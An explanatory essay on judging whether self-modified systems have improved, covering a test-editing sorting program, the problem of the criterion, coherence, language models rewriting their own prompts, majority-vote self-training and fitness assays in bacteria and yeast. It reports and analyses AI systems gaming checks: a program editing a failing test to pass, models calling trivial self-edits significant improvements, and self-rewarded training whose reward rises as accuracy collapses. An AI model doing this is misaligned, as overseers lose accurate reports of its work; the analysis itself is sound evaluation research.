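# How to judge whether a self-modified system has really improved

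## What it means for a self-modified system to be better

A self-modified system is one whose own operation produced at least part of its present design. One example is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, when it compiles the next version of itself. Another is a game program that sets its own parameters by playing against copies of itself. A population of bacteria also qualifies, since its genes change as the bacteria copy them. A scientific theory qualifies more loosely, if the people who revise it count as part of the system. Judging such a system means comparing the incumbent, the version now in use, with the candidate, the changed version that may replace it.

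Self-modification does not guarantee improvement. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites a scale by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy whose lowest level is change that does not necessarily bring improvement. The example given is the polymorphic virus, a malicious program that keeps rewriting its own code but still does the same job. Improvement is also hard to judge because the system often helps judge it. The system may have written the tests, chosen the measure or reported its own progress, and whatever went wrong in the modification may have affected that work too.

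### What a system can change

Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, separates three things that people tend to run together. Rules govern how the system works from moment to moment. A mechanism revises the rules. A criterion ranks the revisions, so that the system keeps some and drops others. In a neural network the weights (the numbers that fix how it responds to an input) play the part of rules, the optimizer that adjusts them is a mechanism, and the loss function, which scores how wrong the outputs are, is a criterion. Koch writes a single step of revision as

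$$R_j(t+1) = M_{i\to j}(t)\,\big(R_j(t),\, N_t,\, W_t\big)$$

Here the mechanism $M$ takes the old rule $R_j$, the criterion $N$ and the state of the surroundings $W$, and returns a new rule, leaving the criterion unchanged. A system can also revise its mechanism or, in principle, its criterion, though Koch finds no uncontroversial case of an artificial system revising its own criterion from within.

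A change in behaviour is compatible with any of these cases. Koch proposes a transfer test to tell them apart. If only a rule changed, the system has learned something new but should keep learning in much the same way. If the mechanism changed, its way of learning should change on several tasks.

Whether a change counts as *self*-modification depends on where you draw the system's boundary. If an outside trainer adjusts a network, the network does not modify itself, but the system made up of the network and its optimizer may. Koch asks only that the evaluator state the boundary and not move it from one example to the next without saying so.

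### A program that edits its own tests

For example, a small program might sort lists of numbers into ascending order. It has a file of 100 tests, each pairing a list with an expected output. Its editing procedure can rewrite the sorting routine or the tests, and it keeps an edit if at least as many tests pass as before. In Koch's terms, the sorting routine is the rule, the editing procedure is the mechanism, and the criterion is the test file together with the instruction to keep whatever does no worse on it.

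Suppose the incumbent uses insertion sort, which takes the numbers one by one and slides each into place among those already in order. Sorting 1,000 numbers this way can take 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 comparisons. The program replaces insertion sort with merge sort, which halves the list, sorts each half in the same way and merges the results. Merge sort never needs more than 8,977 comparisons for 1,000 numbers, so the candidate is better for anyone who cares about the worst case.

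Now suppose the program keeps insertion sort but builds the ordered part from the right end of the list instead of the left. On a particular list the count may go up or down a little, but the worst case and the average over all possible orderings stay the same. By this criterion the candidate is neither better nor worse, even though every line of its code may have changed.

Suppose the current version of a self-modifying sorting program drops repeated numbers, so that given 3, 1, 3 it returns 1, 3. It passes 99 of its 100 tests and fails the one that expects 1, 3, 3. The program can either repair its sorting routine or edit the test to expect 1, 3. With either change it passes all 100 tests, and its own record of the result looks the same. Editing the test makes the program more coherent, in the sense that its outputs and tests now agree, but it sorts no better than before.

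Editing a test is not always cheating. The person who commissioned the program may have wanted a list of distinct values, in which case the test was wrong and editing it was the correct repair. Changing the routine to pass the original test would then have introduced an error. Whether the edit was correct depends on what that person wanted, which cannot be determined from the routine or the test file.

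### Better as a relation

A complete claim that a system is better therefore has the form "candidate $c$ is better than incumbent $i$ by criterion $K$ over the range of conditions $D$", or $c \succ_{K,D} i$. If any of the four is missing, the claim is undecided, just as "Vienna is farther" is undecided until we know from where and than what.

The sorting routines show that which system is better can depend heavily on $D$, even when the systems themselves stay the same. If a list of 1,000 numbers is already in order, insertion sort checks each number against its neighbour and stops after 999 comparisons, while a plain merge sort makes about 4,900. If the list is in exactly reverse order, insertion sort makes 499,500 comparisons and merge sort about 5,000. On a mix of the two kinds of list, merge sort makes fewer comparisons on average when more than about one list in 127 is reversed. Below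 that proportion, insertion sort, the old routine, is better.

Changing the criterion can also reverse the verdict. Insertion sort needs memory for one extra number, while the usual merge sort needs memory for roughly a second copy of the list, so switching to merge sort may not be an improvement on a device with very little memory. Even when the criterion and range are fixed, someone has to decide whether the candidate must do better in every condition, on average, or in the worst one.

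Koch also requires "local evaluative closure", which means that whatever is used to evaluate a change must stay stable during the evaluation, though it may be revised later. The program that edited its test scored 99 and 100 on two different test files, so the difference between those scores is meaningless. An ordinary comparison should score both versions on the same file. It is harder to decide what to do when a system has permanently revised its criterion.

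### The problem of the criterion

Someone has to supply $K$, and should presumably supply a good one, but judging whether it is good requires a further standard. Ancient philosophers faced the same difficulty. The Stoics and the Epicureans held that certain impressions could serve as a criterion of truth, a way to find out what is so. The sceptic Sextus Empiricus replied that the mind has access only to impressions, never to the objects themselves, so it cannot tell which impressions are faithful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* reports that he compared the mind to a person who has seen a picture of Socrates but never Socrates, and so cannot know whether the picture is a likeness. Sextus also passed on a set of sceptical strategies against attempts to justify a belief. If each ground needs a further ground, the chain never ends. If the chain stops somewhere, it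 stops at a bare assumption. If it circles back, two claims rest on each other and neither has independent support.

Chisholm (1982), in *The Problem of the Criterion*, did most to bring the puzzle back into modern philosophy. He uses the example of apples, which we can sort into good and bad because we already know how good ones look and taste. To sort beliefs, we seem to need a method first. But methods can also be good or bad, and we recognise a good one by seeing that it picks out the good beliefs, which we needed the method to identify. The sorting program has the same problem. Its tests are sound if they check for the right outputs, but it can only tell which outputs are right by using those tests.

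Chisholm allows three replies. A *particularist* starts from cases she believes she knows and works out a criterion from them. A *methodist* starts from a criterion and uses it to decide the cases. The sceptic holds that neither can come before the other, so nobody can begin. The first two replies have counterparts in engineering. A test file, which lists cases with their answers, is particularist, while a formal specification is methodist.

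Chisholm sides with the particularist. He argues that a broad criterion adopted at the outset is arbitrary, and that the best-known example, the empiricist rule that knowledge must derive from sensation, led Hume to reject most of what we know. His positive case is thin. He admits that his reply begs the question, but argues that scepticism does too, since the sceptic assumes that neither question has an independent answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* records Robert Amico's objection that a reply with no independent reasons against its rivals is not a solution. Chisholm agreed that his reply was not a solution, but thought particularism the best of a bad set of options because it at least lets inquiry proceed.

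Other philosophers, rather than starting from either cases or a criterion, adjust the two against each other until they fit together as well as they can. This is called reflective equilibrium, and it seems close to how careful people revise their standards. But it also describes a program that edits its routine and its tests until they match, and both can still be wrong when they do.

### Repairs from within

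The most useful reply here came from Otto Neurath, a social scientist and leading member of the Vienna Circle of philosophers. He thought that no observation report was so basic that it would never need revision, though some of his colleagues hoped to base science on such reports. "We are like sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea," he wrote in 1932, with no dry dock in which to take it apart and start again from the best pieces. Similarly, inquirers have to rely on some of their beliefs while they revise others, and any belief may eventually need revision. When a theory and an observation report conflict, scientists may reject the report.

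So one can begin without a certified criterion, which avoids the regress. But the freedom to discard reports looks dangerous. Neurath tested a statement by whether it fit with the statements already accepted, and the program's rewriting of its inconvenient test could be defended in the same way. Moritz Schlick, another member of the Circle, wanted fixed points in immediate experience for this sort of reason. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Otto Neurath* explains, by Schlick's own account these fixed points do not occur within science, and no scientific statement follows from them.

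Neurath relied instead on what he called controls. He wanted an observation report to carry the observer's name, the time and the place, so that other people could ask whether the observer was hallucinating or the instrument was broken. The community then decides whether to keep the report. Everyone is aboard the ship and fallible, but no sailor can strike out a record alone, as the sorting program could.

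A standard is external if the system being judged controls neither its content nor its result. A program that cannot change the test file still controls the result if it writes the line reporting how many tests passed. If a program wrote the tests, it controls the content even when an outsider runs them. Control also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn, since the test file lies outside the sorting routine but inside the program as a whole, so Koch's demand applies here too.

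A system cannot adjust a standard that is external in this sense to suit the candidate, but the standard doesn't have to be neutral or outside every point of view. Cardinal Mercier, whose work led Chisholm to the problem, insisted that the ultimate criterion of truth must be internal to the mind, because one can always doubt an outside authority. This seems right about ultimate criteria, but an external standard doesn't have to be ultimate. It can be mistaken, and people can repair it later.

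### Four external standards

Four kinds of standard can meet this condition. The first, *observation*, compares what a system predicts, or what it should bring about, with what actually happens. It is the standard to use when it is unclear whether the new version represents the world accurately. For example, if the sorting program predicts that tonight's run will take four minutes, a clock that the program cannot set can show whether the prediction was correct.

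*Invariance* means staying the same when something that should not matter changes, such as wording, order, units or the choice of judge. An evaluator varies these to learn whether the system has improved or only scores better under one way of testing it. For example, a candidate that wins with the tests in one order but loses when they are shuffled won because of the order.

Before *proof checking*, someone must write a specification, a formal statement of what the system must do. A specification for a sorting program could require that the output be in ascending order and contain every number exactly as often as the input did. A separate checker then goes line by line through a proof that the program meets this requirement. If the proof is valid, the program meets the requirement for every list the specification covers, including lists nobody will ever try.

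*Measured performance*, the most familiar of the four, means running both versions on the same tasks and comparing their scores. The difference in scores shows how large the gain is on tasks like those. The score is nearly always a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. For example, an evaluator might count comparisons per list instead of measuring the time people spend waiting, but a routine can make fewer comparisons and still waste time moving data.

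### The acceptance gate

The *acceptance gate* is the procedure by which a person or system decides whether the candidate replaces the incumbent. A *sound* gate never accepts a non-improvement, and a *complete* gate never rejects an improvement, where "improvement" means better by the stated criterion over the stated conditions. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

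The purest design for a sound gate is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of its own code provided it first proves the rewrite beneficial. It must forgo any improvement it cannot prove. Zhang and colleagues prove that improvement is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can always correctly determine whether an arbitrary modification is an improvement. A gate that always gives an answer therefore cannot be both sound and complete for every possible modification.

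This result does not apply to narrower claims. To find out which of two sorting routines makes fewer comparisons on average over lists of five distinct numbers, one can run both on all 120 orderings and count. A gate built on that count is sound and complete for that claim. Most claims of interest cover far too many cases to check this way. Zhang and colleagues report that practical self-improving systems rely on statistical estimates and outside benchmarks instead of the Gödel machine's guarantee, so their gates can accept changes that are not improvements and reject changes that are.

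A wrong rejection is easier to undo than a wrong acceptance, because the incumbent stays in place and the system can propose the same change again. When a faulty candidate is accepted, it becomes the new incumbent, and the next candidate only has to look good compared with it. Koch warns that if the change affected the mechanism that makes revisions, it can also impair the system's ability to detect or correct later changes.

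## What internal coherence can and cannot show

A self-modified system usually shows signs of improvement by its own standards. It passes its own tests, its outputs agree with one another, or it reports that the latest change was an improvement. Whoever runs the acceptance gate has to decide how much weight to give these signs. Most of them are evidence of coherence, meaning agreement among the system's own beliefs, outputs, aims and tests. Philosophers studied the value of coherence long before anyone could test the question on a machine.

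### The sure loss

The best-known argument that incoherence is a fault comes from betting. Suppose an agent treats its degree of belief in a claim as the fair price of a ticket that pays one dollar if the claim is true. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the agent has a degree of belief of 0.51 that a claim is true and 0.51 that it is false. The agent will pay 51 cents for each ticket, or $1.02 in all. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent loses 2 cents whatever happens. If the two beliefs added up to 0.98, a bookmaker would buy both tickets from the agent, who would again lose 2 cents. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The encyclopedia notes that the statistician Bruno de Finetti called beliefs that allow one "incoherent".

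The bookmaker doesn't need to know anything about the claim, so an evaluator can find this fault by reading the agent's odds, without checking them against the world.

But an agent can become coherent and end up worse. Suppose a claim is true half the time, and the agent assigns a probability of 0.51 to both the claim and its negation. It loses 2 cents when it buys a pair of $1 tickets, one on each. If it revises the probabilities to 0.99 and 0.01, they add up to 1, so there is no Dutch book. But the agent will now pay 99 cents for a ticket on the claim that is worth 50 cents on average, and a bettor who knows how often the claim is true can take an average of 49 cents from it per ticket.

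### When agreement is evidence

Coherence is more useful when several sources report on the same matter. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann describe it as a property that, other things being equal, raises our confidence in a set of reports when the sources are independent and partly reliable.

Agreement between two witnesses can greatly raise the probability that they are right. Suppose a question has ten possible answers, all equally likely beforehand, and two witnesses each get such questions right 40% of the time. Neither influences the other, and a mistaken witness is equally likely to give any of the nine wrong answers. Both are right with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and they agree on a wrong answer with probability 9 × (0.6/9)² = 0.04. So if they agree, they are right with probability 0.16/0.20, or 80%, compared with 40% for either witness alone.

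Now suppose every mistaken witness believes the same popular misconception. The witnesses still agree on the right answer with probability 0.16, but they agree on the misconception with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. An agreeing pair is right only 31% of the time, compared with 40% for one witness alone. If the second witness just copies the first, the pair is also right 40% of the time.

The parts of a self-modified system are rarely independent of each other. The same network may produce the answer, the test for the answer (as when coding agents write their own tests) and the judgment that the test went well, so a mistake in one is likely to appear in the others.

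### Coherence without contact

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* defines coherentism as the denial that all justified belief rests on a foundation of beliefs justified without inference. Coherentists usually add that beliefs are justified by supporting one another. The standard complaint, known as the isolation objection, is that a set of beliefs can fit together perfectly and have no connection to the real world. A carefully plotted novel is coherent, for example, and its author can fix a contradiction without learning anything about real events.

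A coherentist can reply that the system must include observations, which arrive whether or not they fit, and must cohere with them. This requirement is sensible, but it makes observations the system's connection to the world, and a system that can discard them at will loses that connection.

A more modest hope is that extra coherence at least makes a set of claims more probable when everything else is equal. Bovens and Hartmann, in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, argue that even this fails in general. In their kind of model, a separate witness reports each of $n$ claims. Let $a_i$ be the prior probability that exactly $i$ of the claims are false. Let $x$ be the chance that a witness reports a false claim divided by the chance that the witness reports a true one, so that $x=0$ for a perfect witness and $x=1$ for a useless one. If the witnesses are independent and equally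 reliable, Bayes's theorem gives

$$P(\text{all true} \mid \text{all reported}) = \frac{a_0}{a_0 + a_1x + a_2x^2 + \dots + a_nx^n}$$

"Everything else equal" means that two sets have the same $n$, $a_0$ and $x$. They can then differ only in how the remaining probability is spread over the other cases, which depends on how the claims fit together. For example, one set of three claims might have $(a_0,a_1,a_2,a_3) = (0.1, 0.3, 0, 0.6)$ and another $(0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0)$. With good witnesses, at $x=0.1$, the first set is 77% probable and the second 79%. With poorer witnesses, at $x=0.5$, the first is 31% probable and the second 27%. The order reverses even though the claims are the same, so no fixed ranking of the two sets by coherence can match both results.

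This can't happen with only two claims, because the set with the smaller $a_1$ is then more probable at every level of reliability. The impossibility result therefore needs sets of three or more claims, and it also assumes that coherence ranks all such sets in a single order. Hartmann and Bovens (2005) attribute the problem to coherence having several components, which do not combine into a single measure.

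Olsson's *Bayesian Epistemology* surveys efforts to restate coherentism in terms of probability, and Olsson also proved an impossibility result of his own. In his model, two witnesses independently assert the same claim, and the judge is unsure whether each one is reliable or only guessing. An unlikely claim has a lower prior, but two guessers are also less likely to agree on it by chance, so agreement is stronger evidence that the witnesses are reliable. Which effect is larger depends on how reliable they seemed at the start. Suppose a guesser asserts a claim with a probability equal to the claim's prior. If each witness has a 50% chance of being reliable, agreement raises the probability of a claim with a prior of 10% to 93%, but raises that of a claim with a prior of one third to only 89%. If each has a 10% chance of being reliable, the probabilities rise to 33% and 47%, so the claim with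 the higher prior remains more probable.

Schupbach (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism*, replies that the Bovens and Hartmann result depends on what one holds fixed, and that other plausible choices avoid it. He may be right, and agreement can still be useful in a particular case where the judge knows the sources. But both results assume conditions very favourable to coherence, with independent witnesses who are each somewhat credible. An evaluator who knows only that the candidate is more coherent than the incumbent has less information than that.

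### Models that rewrote their own instructions

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, tested how closely a system's account of its own progress matches a check on its behaviour. He gave six language models tools to rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation. Each model began with an empty prompt. It drafted a new version, tried it in conversations, and either adopted the change or declared that no further change would help. Stroganov told the models to make themselves better in some runs and happier in others, and set no goal in the rest. He ran each of these three conditions three times per model, for a total of 54 runs.

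The models differed greatly in how readily they approved their own work. Claude Opus 4.5 adopted 25 of its 88 drafts and stopped on its own in all nine runs. GPT-4o adopted 243 of 252 and stopped on its own in one run. Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101 versions, and the model still had not declared itself finished. At version 50 it reported a significant improvement in empathy and cultural insight, though it had mainly swapped adjectives and section labels, such as "Dynamic" for "Adaptive". Grok-4 added the words "health literacy" to one bullet point and called the result "a genuine step forward".

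A small edit could still matter, so Stroganov ran a blind audit of the runs in which the models had tried to improve themselves. He took a test question that the model had set itself and generated two fresh answers, one under the old prompt and one under the new. A judge saw them only as "Answer 1" and "Answer 2" and picked the better one, then compared the pair again in the opposite order. The choice counted only if the judge picked the same answer both times. Otherwise Stroganov recorded the pair as indistinguishable, since a judge that always prefers whatever comes first would pick each answer once.

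| Model | Comparisons | New prompt better | Old prompt better | Indistinguishable |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

He left out the sixth model, Gemini-3 Pro, because its base model was no longer available. In total, the new prompt won 18 of 76 comparisons and lost 16, although the models had adopted all of these changes.

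The samples are small. GPT-5.1 lost 8 comparisons and won 3, but 11 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 23% of the time, and its 18 comparisons come from only nine prompt changes. Opus's good record comes mostly from its first step, when it went from having no prompt to using one it wrote itself. Its later changes were tested in only four comparisons, with two wins, one loss and one tie. Across all five models, the first self-written prompt beat having no prompt in 9 of 16 comparisons.

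The judge was the same language model that had written the prompts, working under the old prompt. This matters most for GPT-4o. Its 20 ties could mean that the edits changed nothing, or that the order of the answers affects GPT-4o so strongly that it would have switched its verdict on almost any pair. Testing it on pairs of plainly unequal answers would help to separate the two explanations. Stroganov also used a second judge, the same model with no self-written prompt, and its verdicts matched the first judge's in 51 of the 60 comparisons where the old prompt was not empty. In the other 16, the old prompt was empty, so the two judges had the same configuration and their agreement in 15 cases adds almost no evidence. Even when their prompts differed, the judges used the same network and presumably shared many of its blind spots.

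Stroganov screened 631 of the models' notes and declarations and found none that addressed whether an apparent gain might be noise, and no model repeated a test to check.

### When making a system coherent does improve it

There are conditions under which greater coherence provably helps. Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025), in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, call a model coherent if it gives the same distribution of answers to inputs that mean the same thing, such as a question and its paraphrase. Their method replaces the original model $\pi_0$ with the nearest coherent model $\hat\pi$. If the ideal model $\pi^*$ is itself coherent, and is among the models the method can choose from, then

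$$D(\pi^*,\hat\pi) \le D(\pi^*,\pi_0) - D(\hat\pi,\pi_0)$$

where $D$ measures the average distance between two models. The new model is closer to the ideal by at least the distance it moved.

Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 to a question and 0.5 to its paraphrase, and both come up equally often. The nearest coherent model by squared distance gives 0.7 to each. If the ideal is 0.8 for both, the average squared error falls from 0.05 to 0.01. If the ideal is 0 for both because the correct answer is "no", the error falls from 0.53 to 0.49. The gain is 0.04 either way, so the theorem holds, but in the second case the improved model still answers "yes" 70% of the time.

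The guarantee also requires the paraphrase to mean the same thing as the original question. If the two questions differ subtly, and the model's answers of 0.9 and 0.5 were both right, averaging them raises the error from 0 to 0.04. Someone has to know which inputs are equivalent, because the model's answers alone cannot establish it. Mohri and colleagues extend the guarantee to ideals that are not perfectly coherent and to finite samples. Their other results suggest that one change can count as an improvement by many distance measures at once only under very restrictive assumptions.

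*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines coherence more broadly, as the logarithm of the probability of all a model's answers taken together. That probability is the probability of the first answer, times that of the second given the first, and so on. If the first answer has probability 1/2 and the second, given the first, has probability 1/4, the pair has probability 1/8 and a coherence of −3 bits. To raise coherence, the paper's algorithm picks one question at a time and redraws its answer given all the other answers.

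Qiu and colleagues argue that methods of this kind sometimes match training on correct answers because the supervision is already in the pretrained model, which learned from a great deal of human text. They prove that, among methods that favour answers easy to compress, using the prior closest to the true distribution gives the best guaranteed lower bound on accuracy. This theorem assumes some correct answers to learn from, and they offer only a conjecture about when coherence alone is enough. The method thus works when the model is already roughly right about the world, and the isolation objection is compatible with such a model improving by becoming more coherent.

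### Training on the majority answer

The most direct experiments reward a model for agreeing with itself. The model answers each problem many times, the trainer treats the most common final answer as correct, and reinforcement learning makes answers that match it more likely.

This works surprisingly well at first. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model in this way, sampling 32 answers per problem. At its peak, it scored about twice as high as the original model on competition problems outside its training set. With two of the three training sets, it roughly matched the best scores from training on correct answers. In *CoRE*, Mehrish and Vascon (2026) report that majority-vote training on the test problems, without their answers, raised scores by an average of 20.4 points across 42 model-benchmark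 pairs.

With the third and hardest training set, Shafayat and colleagues saw accuracy peak after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then fall, while the reward the model gave itself rose sharply. The model had begun to print near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a smaller model that calculated the correct mass of sugar for a solution, 68.4 grams, but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a problem about a spinning wheel. Both answers earned full reward because all the model's sampled answers to each problem agreed.

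He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show why the reward can rise without accuracy. If the majority answer has probability $p$, then training to completion on that reward takes it to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

where $\beta$ sets how firmly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Correctness appears nowhere in the formula. Suppose $e^{1/\beta}=2$, and on some problem a wrong answer has 40% of the probability and the right one 35%. After three such rounds the wrong answer has 84% and the right one 9%. Real training steps go only part of the way each time, but in the same direction. He and colleagues tried five rewards based on a model's own agreement or confidence, and nearly every setting eventually got worse. Their most stable one lasted about 1,000 steps. Small training sets were an exception, since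 the model could adjust to a few problems without changing its behaviour everywhere.

The early gains are surprisingly large given how many majority answers are wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each training step adds up the adjustments from a batch of problems. If correct labels push the model in a shared direction while wrong labels push it in unrelated ones, quadrupling the batch size quadruples the useful part of the total but only doubles the error. In five models, Wilson and colleagues found that majority-vote errors were about as unrelated as random noise, and that the expected adjustment pointed the same way as with correct labels.

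They also corrupted correct labels. Flipping up to 30% at random left the direction intact, but flipping the same share by a rule that targeted the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones destroyed it. The finding applies to single training steps, and the model trained on correct answers still finished ahead. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping early, at a point chosen by testing on a few problems with known answers. This works because the model does not control the known answers.

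### How much weight to give agreement

Incoherence in a system is evidence of a fault, and an evaluator should investigate it even without knowing which of the conflicting parts is wrong. Agreement among the parts is only weak evidence that the system is good, unless the parts make errors independently of each other.

Checking whether two judges are independent requires some questions with known answers. If each judge gets 20 out of 100 such questions wrong and their errors are independent, they should both be wrong on about 4. If they are both wrong on 18, the second judge is close to a copy of the first, and its agreement should barely affect the verdict.

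## Choosing what to compare the new version with

Even a reliable, independent judge can measure only how well the candidate does. To call the candidate better, the evaluator also needs results for something else under the same conditions. The incumbent is the obvious choice, but not always the most informative one.

### Keeping the old version in working order

An evaluator who has the incumbent's old score on file still needs to run the incumbent again, because its score can change while the system stays the same. The machines may have become faster, the people marking the answers may have become more lenient, or the incumbent may have scored unusually well by chance. A candidate that scores 74 today appears to beat an incumbent that scored 70 last year, but it is worse if the incumbent would score 75 today. Someone therefore has to keep the incumbent in working order, along with everything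 it needs to run. Old versions are easy to lose, as Stroganov found with one of his six models.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI systems that make lasting changes to themselves. One benchmark it covers, Trace Evolution Bench, rescores an unchanged agent with the same random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) as the changed one. The spread in the unchanged agent's scores suggests how large a difference must be to reflect more than chance.

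### Bacteria in a freezer

Biologists can keep old versions of bacteria alive for decades by freezing them. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *Escherichia coli* from one strain and a mutant of it that differs in a harmless marker. Every day his laboratory moves 1% of each population into fresh medium with a little glucose, where the bacteria multiply about a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations (log₂ 100). Every 500 generations the researchers freeze a sample at −80°C. They can later thaw an ancestor and make it compete with descendants tens of thousands of generations younger.

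Wiser and Lenski (2015), in *A Comparison of Methods to Measure Fitness in Escherichia coli*, describe how such a contest works. The researchers thaw both competitors and grow them overnight in rich broth. Each then spends a day alone in the experiment's glucose medium, so that neither starts the contest straight from the freezer. The researchers mix equal volumes of the two in one flask and spread a sample on a plate at once, then another after 24 hours. Because of the marker, one competitor forms red colonies and the other white, so the researchers can count both. They calculate relative fitness as

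$$w = \frac{\ln(A_f/A_i)}{\ln(B_f/B_i)}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the numbers of descendants and ancestors, and $i$ and $f$ mark the start and finish. This is the ratio of the number of times each population doubled. If the descendants multiply 180-fold and the ancestors 21-fold, they double about 7.5 and 4.4 times, so $w$ is about 1.7. If they started in equal numbers, the descendants now outnumber the ancestors by more than eight to one.

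In the population Wiser and Lenski studied, fitness rose from 1 to about 1.8 over 50,000 generations. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, tested whether such gains were approaching a limit. Earlier work had fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations. The first levels off, while the second keeps rising ever more slowly, following $w = (0.00515\,t + 1)^{0.0950}$ for generation $t$. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the first curve predicts a gain of 1.3% and the second a gain of 3.9%, to an average fitness of about 1.72. In more than 1,100 new contests, nine of the populations gained an average of 5.1%, so there was no sign of a limit.

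A distant ancestor is a poor opponent for measuring small late gains because few of its cells remain to be counted at the end, about one colony in ten in the example above. Lenski and colleagues therefore used bacteria from generation 40,000 as the common opponent and let each contest run for three days. To relate the results to the original ancestor, they had to assume that fitness is *transitive*, meaning that C's advantage over A follows from C's advantage over B and B's over A. If generation 40,000 has a fitness of 1.66 relative to the ancestor, and generation 60,000 has a fitness of 1.05 relative to generation 40,000, then generation 60,000 should have a fitness of 1.66 × 1.05, or about 1.74, relative to the ancestor. The assumption was reasonably accurate. Predictions from the earlier contests against the ancestor correlated at 0.82 with the new measurements and were not consistently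 too high or too low.

All these figures describe competition in that flask, at that temperature, on that food. *The stagnation paradox* points out that the evolved populations yield fewer cells than the ancestor when each grows on its own, partly because their cells are larger. Someone who wanted as many cells as possible from a flask would prefer the ancestor. One of the twelve populations also evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical in the medium that the others cannot use. The standard contest doesn't work for that population, so Lenski and colleagues left the most striking innovation in the experiment out of their averages.

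### Parents, ancestors and strangers

Lenski and colleagues give a reason to compare evolved bacteria with a distant ancestor rather than with their parent. A mutation may spread because it helps the bacteria compete with their neighbours at the time. A gain over a distant ancestor is more likely to come from doing better in the parts of the environment that have stayed the same.

The difference matters more when the versions develop by competing with one another, as when a game program learns by playing against itself. Thomas Miconi, who studied artificial evolution, distinguished three kinds of progress (summarised in Simione and Nolfi, 2019). *Local* progress means doing better against current competitors, *historical* progress means also doing better against much earlier ones, and *global* progress means also doing better against new ones.

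A running score against current opponents can miss all three. If two populations compete and both improve at the same rate, each keeps winning half its contests, as if neither had changed. *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, by Miconi and Channon, describes a remedy that Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed. The evaluator saves the champion of every generation in both populations, then has each champion from one population play the opposing champions of all earlier generations, marking each win with a dot on a triangular grid. If progress is steady, dots fill the triangle. If a later champion has no dot against an opponent that an earlier champion beat, it has lost an ability its ancestor had.

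The roboticists Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano extended the grid to a full square by adding opponents from later generations, which requires 250,000 contests for 500 generations. Miconi and Channon evolved simulated creatures that fight over a cube, and needed only 2,500 contests because they used about every tenth champion. Sampling can miss a brief lapse but should still show a lasting one. In one run, many of the champions after about generation 120 won and lost against much the same opponents, which suggested that the population had settled on one type of creature and was only refining it.

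Beating every ancestor still doesn't establish global progress. Nolfi and Floreano evolved predators and prey in two ways. In one run, each generation faced only the latest opposing champion, and in the other it also faced earlier champions. The second method produced individuals better at beating their own ancestors' opponents, yet in some circumstances they lost to individuals from the first run. Miconi and Channon concluded that an evaluator should also match individuals from separate runs against each other, since a system's own history contains only a small sample of possible opponents.

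### When every version beats its parent

Three versions of a game program can beat each other in a circle: B beats A in 60% of games, C beats B in 60%, and A beats C in 60%. A gate that compares each candidate only with its parent will accept B and then C. If A later comes up again as a candidate, the gate will accept it too, and the program will be back where it started even though every test was fair and every result was correct.

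Ratings can make this look like a large improvement. The Elo system used in chess turns a 60% win rate into a lead of about 70 points, and an evaluator who compares only successive versions will add these leads together. The sum puts C 141 points above A, which implies that C should win 69% of their games, but it wins 40%. After nine accepted changes, the program is A again, although the added leads total 634 points.

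When all three play each other, each wins half its games overall, so none is best against an even mix of the others. An uneven mix can favor one of them. If 80% of the opponents a program meets are copies of B, 10% are copies of A and 10% are copies of C, then C wins 57% of its games and A wins 43%. C is better than A against this mix, though it loses to A head to head.

*Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast* (Buskirk, Rokes and Lang, 2020) describes a biological case. The study compared yeast from generations 0 (the founder), 335 and 1,000 of one laboratory population. Generation 335 was 3.8% fitter than the founder, and generation 1,000 was 1.2% fitter than generation 335. If the gains had added up, generation 1,000 would have been about 5% fitter than the founder, but it often lost when the two competed. It could win only if it made up a large enough share of the starting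 mixture.

The explanation was a virus in the founder that makes yeast cells secrete a toxin and also protects them from it. By generation 335 the virus had mutated and the cells no longer made the toxin, though they were still immune. Immunity was of no use without the toxin around, and by generation 1,000 they had lost that too. When Buskirk and colleagues removed the virus from the founder, generation 1,000 beat the virus-free founder by 4.3% whatever the starting mixture. So the yeast's own genes had improved, but the population had also lost a defence it didn't need against its recent competitors. A self-modified program could lose an old skill in the same way if its current tests never require it.

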